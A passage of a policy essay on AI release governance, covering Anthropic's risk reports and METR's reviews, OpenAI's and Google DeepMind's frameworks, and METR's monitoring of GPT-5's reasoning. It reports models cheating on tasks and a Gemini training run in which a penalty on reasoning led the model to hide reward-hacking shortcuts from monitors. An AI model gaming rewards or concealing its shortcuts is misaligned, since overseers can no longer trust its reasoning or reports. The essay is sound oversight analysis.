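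Defenders of the authorization process can answer that oversight continues after authorization. Under the NIST framework, agencies keep assessing controls while a system is in use, and the official can withdraw the authorization. M-25-21 requires monitoring that can detect changes to an AI system or to the way people use it. If the vendor updates the CV tool and its shortlisting rates for women fall, the agency should notice and act. This is a good answer in principle, because tests before deployment cannot cover later versions of the model.

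Official evaluations suggest that agencies often fail to carry out continuous monitoring. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found full continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. Most of the agencies believed they were monitoring their systems but could not produce the evidence. The Small Business Administration had a monitoring plan for one system but could not show that it had followed the plan. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but FedRAMP also notes that inspectors general and GAO commonly find agencies failing to monitor their cloud services properly. FedRAMP adds that an agency that doesn't monitor a service must accept the resulting risk.

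GAO examined security, which agencies have had years to learn to monitor. Monitoring a model for changes in its decisions is newer, and in April NASA was still developing the monitoring protocols for its one high-impact AI use.

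## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and one other officer read an assessment of the company's models and decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. Their role is roughly that of an authorizing official in a federal agency. The procedure comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, first published in September 2023 and rewritten in February 2026.

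### How Anthropic produces a risk report

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to delay only in narrower circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

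The rewrite also introduced risk reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models. A report also covers internal models if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described, either from automated research or from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). For each threat, the company sets out what its models can do, how they behave, which safeguards it has in place and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, an explanation that California's SB 53 doesn't require.

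The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), sets out its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims, much like an assurance case. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A limitations section lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes.

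The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review may catch errors, but it is hardly independent. Anthropic warns in its policy's recommendations for the industry that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and could then manipulate the evidence.

### Who reviews the report and who decides

Anthropic's experts draft the report, ask colleagues to look for weaknesses and usually consult trusted outsiders. The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board.

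The board and the trust must themselves approve a report only if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the marginal risk argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Outside review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether these conditions hold. The trust can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust gained both powers in April.

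A compulsory outside review can begin after the decision it concerns. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then send it to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. However, Anthropic intends to work toward finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report.

By the test in the first section, the policy separates review from authorization. A reviewer's objection is made public but binds no one, and two identifiable people must judge whether the evidence is good enough. One of them, the chief executive, is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic seems to regard this arrangement as temporary, since its recommendations for the industry would have third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

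About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a clean result would not mean anyone had found the models safe.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has done most of the published outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first, a pilot in 2025, METR received an unredacted report on sabotage by Claude models and a draft of Anthropic's internal criticism of that report. Anthropic then wrote a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

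METR's reviewers were more critical of the February 2026 risk report. In one section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The fear is that a model able to do researchers' work could speed up the development of weapons, or of AI itself, too much for anyone to respond in time. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show that it lacked this ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

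The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that someone who chose it could have had any figure from 0% to 50% in mind. If every respondent had put the chance at 40%, which is far from very low, they would all have chosen that answer and the result would have looked unanimous.

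Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers suggested low risk, so the survey would not have revealed whether any of them had misread the question in the other direction. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, found no sign of strong pressure and so rated this a minor issue.

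The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs on "ruling out or in" a higher level of safeguards, and the table containing the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately, because its own randomized trials had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work.

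Anthropic wrote in its report that none of the survey participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR, Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer.

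### A true conclusion without enough evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It recorded its view of Anthropic's reasoning separately from its view of each claim:

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not close to doing so | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
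| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The same would be true if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

The second row is the step from the evidence to the conclusion. METR was unsure of this step because ruling out full automation would not rule out AI greatly speeding up research. For example, models might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyze all the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably correct but needed an argument.

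METR's confidence in the conclusion came largely from evidence outside the original report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but this evidence was helpful rather than sufficient on its own. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

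A report's conclusion can therefore be true even if its argument does not establish it. This matters because people make decisions before they know the outcome. Someone reading the report in February could not yet know how months of public use would turn out. By late April, the same reader had much better grounds for relying on the same claim, though Anthropic's argument had not changed.

In this report's terms, the miscounted answer is a failure of authenticity, while the coarse answer scale is a failure of relevance. If Anthropic had correctly reported 15 answers and one blank from the start, the survey would still have been weak evidence, because its lowest option was "<50%". An excellent survey can also lose its value if the company summarizes it wrongly. Anthropic could correct the miscount by changing a sentence, but fixing the answer scale required a new survey.

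METR gave Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in mid-April, then finished two versions of the review. The original criticizes the risk report as METR received it. The updated version no longer counts the missing answer against Anthropic, because METR expected the company to correct it. This version rates the presentation of the evidence "sufficient". It still describes the error, but in a footnote and an appendix, so someone who read only the ratings could miss it. METR published both versions and recommends the original.

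The review was also out of date when it was published. It covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR notes that it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then. The review was therefore of little help in deciding whether to trust Anthropic's newest model.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a news story on Webull. It thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It also began to treat its models as though they could significantly help people make biological or chemical weapons.

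Anthropic was less cautious about how much AI had sped up its own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup as considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which put the central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was probably an overestimate, but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

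METR then used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times for one leading indicator. It therefore considered "roughly two" a more informative description than "less than two".

The public wording, "not yet", was consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it suggests a clear gap. The shortfall of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. When METR later estimated the acceleration from benchmark scores, its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Only readers of the private version learned that the company might already have passed the mark.

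The public version left out the doubt about the estimate, which is a form of selective reporting. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission. Nobody forged anything, and the estimate did come from the stated source.

### The warning threshold

A factor of two matters because of the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which means that Anthropic must

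- observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, as well as twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and
- find it plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and not just more staff or more computing power.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In the policy's example, "effective" scale normally grows ninefold per year, because computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this.

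Anthropic revised the threshold on July 8, one week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. The revision excludes a case in which AI speeds up research but other causes slow it down, leaving the overall pace constant. The company argued that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, is generally wary of such revisions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that a developer whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic's reason has some substance, and the company still had to declare four months later that it had met the revised threshold.

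METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, gives separate verdicts on the risk and the threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is high, so a company can cross it while its current models remain fairly safe.

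On the same day, METR released a much larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

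The study concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Progress on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

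METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was. Given these figures, a doubling is more likely than not to be roughly right, but a reader could reasonably argue for a lower number.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, compared the result with the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She noted on November 6 that Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and she thought it already had. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. The company said it based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

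The policy treats an expected doubling the same as an observed one, so Anthropic did not need to settle whether METR was right about the summer. Anthropic's models now count as highly capable, and outside review is required if a report is significantly redacted. If Anthropic had reached the same conclusion in August, review of that report would also have been required, with comments due 30 days after the reviewer received it. METR reviewed two sections of the report anyway, but its findings came out on October 20 and November 5, more than seven and nine weeks after the end of August.

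Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, the policy commits it to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. A related commitment applies if all of Anthropic's close competitors adopt strong safeguards. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide, and the board and the trust join them if marginal risk is a major part of the case.

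### What METR saw and what Anthropic could remove

The terms of METR's reviews changed considerably during 2026:

| Review | Materials | Anthropic's rights | Removed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | Public report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Veto publication or redact | Nothing |
| August report, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Veto publication or redact | Nothing |
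| August report, automated research, and the study of acceleration | The private report, extensive internal data and interviews with staff | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration |

A company's right to veto a review is a serious weakness even if the company never uses it, because the public sees only the unfavorable reviews that the company tolerates and cannot know whether there were others. METR reduced this problem for the February report by getting permission to tell people throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have asked why if the review had never appeared.

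In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review of the August report "relatively lightweight". They worked from Anthropic's document and did not examine the data behind it. After hearing from the company, they made minor changes to the review but did not change any conclusions. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

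Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) puts the team at six people. They have company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

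Embedded evaluators with access to the data can look for runs that a report left out, which reviewers of a finished document can't do. The reviewers of the misalignment section could find a gap in the argument, but they had to trust that the evidence existed and that Anthropic had described it correctly. The two August wordings show how much such access helps, since METR needed the private version to see that anything was missing.

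The table also shows that Anthropic redacted nothing when METR saw little and a great deal when METR saw nearly everything. A lack of redactions is therefore poor evidence of openness. The February report drew on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, most of which the public never saw. Anthropic summarized this evidence instead of including it in the report, so there was nothing to redact.

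### Relying on evidence that nobody outside can read

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely. But the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR lists important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and says that its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to leave out.

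Disclosing the redactions prevents one kind of deception, because readers know that the public evidence is a selection made by Anthropic. But they can't tell what they would conclude from the full set. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That is possible, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The missing evidence included an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, which a skeptical reader would most want to check.

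Mowshowitz also points out that with the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Scores from unreleased models make that argument much harder to maintain. Outsiders with only public data would therefore have lacked some of the most relevant evidence on this question, however well they analyzed the data they had.

Redaction can be a problem even for a reader who fully trusts the evaluator's honesty. In an invented example, the regulator from the first section thinks a model is safe with probability 0.70 and needs 0.90 to approve it. An honest evaluator examines secret evidence and reports that the risk is low. Evaluators in this young field reach that verdict for 95% of safe models but also, by mistake, for 40% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, so her probability rises to 0.85,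 still below the 0.90 she needs.

Suppose the evaluator publishes the evidence, and other scientists expose half of the mistaken verdicts and none of the correct ones before she has to decide. Only 20% of unsafe models would then keep a favorable verdict, so the ratio doubles to about 4.8 and her probability rises to 0.92, just above her threshold. The evaluator was equally honest in both cases, but here other people had a chance to catch errors of judgment.

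Cotra (2026) makes this argument explicitly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but thinks that, as far as possible, they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on hard scientific questions instead of trusting evaluators' judgment. She was writing in September about the risk of losing control of AI, a subject on which researchers have no settled methods and companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify. She thinks the field most lacks concrete evidence, and that outside investigators should produce more of it instead of checking boxes in a safety case.

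Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from speed, could help set standards. The public could judge the evaluators, because a friendly or careless investigation is much easier to spot when the evidence and methods are public. She concedes that some redaction is unavoidable and that METR withheld its prompts and code when it investigated an incident at OpenAI.

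METR's November study falls well short of her standard, through no obvious fault of METR's. Readers can form their own view of the benchmark scores, but they have to accept METR's judgment on most of the rest.

In its defense, Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It describes evaluators with deep access as the alternative to publication, since they can share evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf. For the November study, it gave the narrower reason of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

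That reason is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up, a detailed account of what made it speed up at one company could spread the danger to others. The company would also want to keep that account from its competitors, so an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. The argument is much weaker for evidence about safety practices, such as how often monitoring catches a misbehaving model, because the public benefits if competitors copy those practices. A sensible compromise might be to redact most of the detail about what caused the acceleration but very little about how safeguards were tested and how they performed.

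An evaluator's independence matters more when readers have to rely on its judgment. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewing organizations with a financial interest in the company. Individual reviewers and their managers also may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. Reviewers' success should not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the November study, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

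These rules deal with money and personal ties better than with access. An evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing what nobody else can see has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and people who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions. METR's published record is some evidence against this worry. METR called the February evidence inadequate, made the miscounted answer public and disputed the wording of the August report. But readers can assess that record mainly because METR could explain its objections in detail. When Anthropic redacts most of the key evidence, readers have a harder time judging whether an evaluator was tough or lenient.

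Other people could check METR's judgment without full publication. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version is misleading. They know the subject well, but they work for the company and many will have a financial stake in it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's study, though he accepts them as a condition of getting it published at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

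Now that Anthropic has met the policy's threshold, it must give at least one outside reviewer a fuller version of any report it significantly redacts, with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require. The next reviewer must also state publicly whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether any are material to a disagreement with the company. The reviewer may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but is otherwise free to criticize. Anthropic's next risk report is due by February 2027 under the policy's timetable.

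## Release decisions under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) identifies who advises on the decision, who makes it and who can reverse it, while Google DeepMind's framework is much vaguer about all three. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU code, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

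### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

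Before release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. They decide in advance which scores suggest that the model has reached a threshold. These tests are only a proxy for what a model can do. For example, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI agent whose code often passed every automated test for a task but very rarely passed a human's review.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. It considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores.

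A model at the High threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence that the safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch an attacker in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Each argument needs its own evidence. For refusals, this could be the results of experts' attempts to get around them.

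OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests with the model's safeguards on, an approach it now calls "flawed". The results would have been authentic but not very relevant, because a model that refuses a standard list of test questions may still help someone who spends a week rewording them.

### Who can overrule the advisory group

After reading both reports, the advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient. The final decision belongs to the chief executive or a designee, who can reject the group's advice or decide without waiting for it. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

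The framework therefore separates review from authorization, but it is less clear about warranted reliance. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the advisory group assesses whether they do. If the group finds that they don't, the chief executive can still accept the remaining risk and release the model. OpenAI could then say that it kept its commitment, either because the chief executive judged the safeguards sufficient or because the commitment always allowed for such a decision. In both cases, the commitment depends on the chief executive's judgment unless the board steps in.

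If OpenAI's leadership overrules its advisory group, outsiders might never learn of it. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for the decision, with redactions where necessary. It does not commit to publishing the group's recommendation. Employees can request a summary of that recommendation, so they are better placed than the public to notice a disagreement.

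The reliability of the reports also depends on the independence of the people who write them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) drew on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW that the research leaders for all three tracked areas report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If so, the assessors at least have a manager whose main job is safety.

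### Google DeepMind's governance function

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and misaligned models. For each risk, it defines a Critical Capability Level, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. The April update added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, at which the harm would be significant but not severe.

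Google staff test a new model before its first outside release. If it reaches none of the critical levels, Google considers the risk acceptable because the model shouldn't be able to contribute much to a serious attack. This is a presumption, since the rule is public and Google can revise its assessment if later monitoring finds a problem. The presumption depends on the quality of the tests, so Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

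If the model has reached a level, staff design safeguards and assess the remaining risk. At a critical level, they also write a safety case. The company can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For risks from automated research and misalignment, that function must also approve high-risk uses inside the company.

The framework's governance section is one paragraph long. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures", but does not specify who sits on the governance function or who can overrule it. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. By the test in the first section, Google separates the evidence, the review and the decision, but an outsider can't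 tell from this text who is entitled to decide.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Capability assessment and residual risk assessment, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Who assesses the safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The same function |
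| Who can reverse the decision | The board | Not specified in the governance section |
| Effect of a rival's release | Can lower the safeguards required, under three conditions | Counts as a factor in judging misuse risk |

Google publishes a good deal about individual models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied the previous version of the framework to that model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and sets out the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. Readers can therefore examine much of Google's reasoning without knowing who accepted it. In the framework, Google also commits to "aim to share" information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

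### When a rival has released a similar model

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both take into account whether other companies' models already pose the same risk. For example, if another company has released a poorly safeguarded model that can help novices make a biological weapon, a second such model may add little danger, because people who want that help can already get it.

OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards. It can then relax the requirements for its own model, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. It must also share information to show that its safeguards are more protective. OpenAI says it would keep them stronger to avoid a "race to the bottom".

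A rival's release can also influence the decision less visibly. When the advisory group assesses any High model, under the framework it should consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the three conditions do not apply to this step. The group could conclude that a safeguard is sufficient partly because similar models are already available, and OpenAI might not regard that as lowering its standard.

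Google's framework mainly takes this second approach. When judging misuse risk, staff can consider whether another public model is equally capable and has weaker protections. Google can also accept weaker security against model theft if competitors protect similar models no better. The framework does not impose OpenAI's conditions, such as a public acknowledgment.

The argument is sound for a single release, but repeated use can weaken it. Suppose the first company's model creates a 2% chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and each of five later models adds 0.3 percentage points. Each later company can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the total has risen to 3.5% without anyone deciding that this is acceptable. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this process, while Anthropic involves its board and its trust when a decision depends heavily on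 the same argument. Google acknowledges the collective problem and argues that some safeguards are much less effective unless the whole industry adopts them.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework is strictest about Critical models. A model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework does not specify them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

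Astra was the first model for which OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this on August 7, 2026. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

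Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on August 7, OpenAI stopped only part of the work, though it could argue that its new security requirements were the missing standard. If it began with the formal finding on September 1, OpenAI had already published an account of its new controls. OpenAI made the finding, wrote the controls and judged whether they were enough, so nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question.

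OpenAI was right to act before it was sure. Pausing some work for a few weeks does far less harm than letting a model attack other people's computers, so a developer can justify a pause with weaker evidence than a release would need. The European Commission's emergency powers are based on similar reasoning.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A complaint in 2026 accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required. The framework's entry on High cybersecurity capability helps explain how people could disagree about this. Read literally, it requires safeguards against misalignment for every High cyber model in "large-scale internal deployment", even models that are poor at working alone. This requirement does not strictly apply to public release, which requires safeguards against misuse.

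A narrower reading is also possible. The same entry says that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could endanger everything else the company does, and describes this as a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. If the safeguards exist to address that danger, OpenAI could reasonably argue that a model without such autonomy does not need them.

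The literal reading is better supported, because the words about autonomy appear in the description of the risk and not in the list of requirements. But OpenAI could satisfy even that reading under the framework's appendix, where "Lack of autonomous capability" is one of the claims that can show a model is safe from misalignment, with autonomy tests as the expected evidence. On this view, OpenAI didn't necessarily need new technical controls, but it did need test results good enough to support the claim, and the advisory group had to assess them. Assuming that the model lacked autonomy without such evidence would have been conflation.

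SB 53 bans misleading statements, so such disputes have legal as well as reputational stakes. But a company can more easily claim the law's good-faith exemption if the rule it is accused of breaking is ambiguous. Clarifying the framework's wording would therefore help enforcement more than adding general commitments.

### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

In its framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation only when it thinks a model warrants it and the evaluation is "available and feasible". METR's 2025 pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 illustrates what an outside evaluator can and cannot establish for itself. METR wanted to know whether GPT-5, or models soon after it, could cause a catastrophic loss of human control.

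METR measured how well GPT-5 could carry out tasks, and used another AI to read the reasoning GPT-5 wrote as it worked. This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and exposed many cases of cheating. METR had some grounds for relying on written reasoning, because it found in related experiments that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it.

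METR could not tell from GPT-5's reasoning how OpenAI had trained the model to reason. If training had taught GPT-5 to keep embarrassing thoughts out of its reasoning, the text would have looked clean anyway. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and reported that the answers made it more confident that the test and monitoring results were not misleading.

METR could not check OpenAI's answers about training, so its conclusion rested partly on the company's word. Those answers are still some evidence, because a false one could badly damage OpenAI if an employee exposed it. The checklist also makes each assumption explicit, so a reader who distrusts one answer can see which conclusions depend on it. However, it covers only what the company knows and is willing to disclose.

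Evaluators' access has since improved, though unevenly. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team can now look for some of these answers itself. In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities. Such tests can show what a model does, but testers must rely on the company's answers about its training unless they can also see training records or interview staff.

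### A penalty on written reasoning

A company can also give an honest but wrong answer to a question about training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

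*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's report on Argon in which Google analyzed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. As training went on, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was learning to behave well.

Solutions with features typical of hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to talk about hacking less.

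Every record in this run could be authentic, since the model wrote the words and nobody needed to edit or select them. The records lost relevance because reasoning that mentions no shortcut became much weaker evidence that the model took no shortcut. If honest solutions never mention a shortcut, the likelihood ratio for such reasoning fell from 1 / 0.112, or about 8.9, to 1 / 0.364, or about 2.7.

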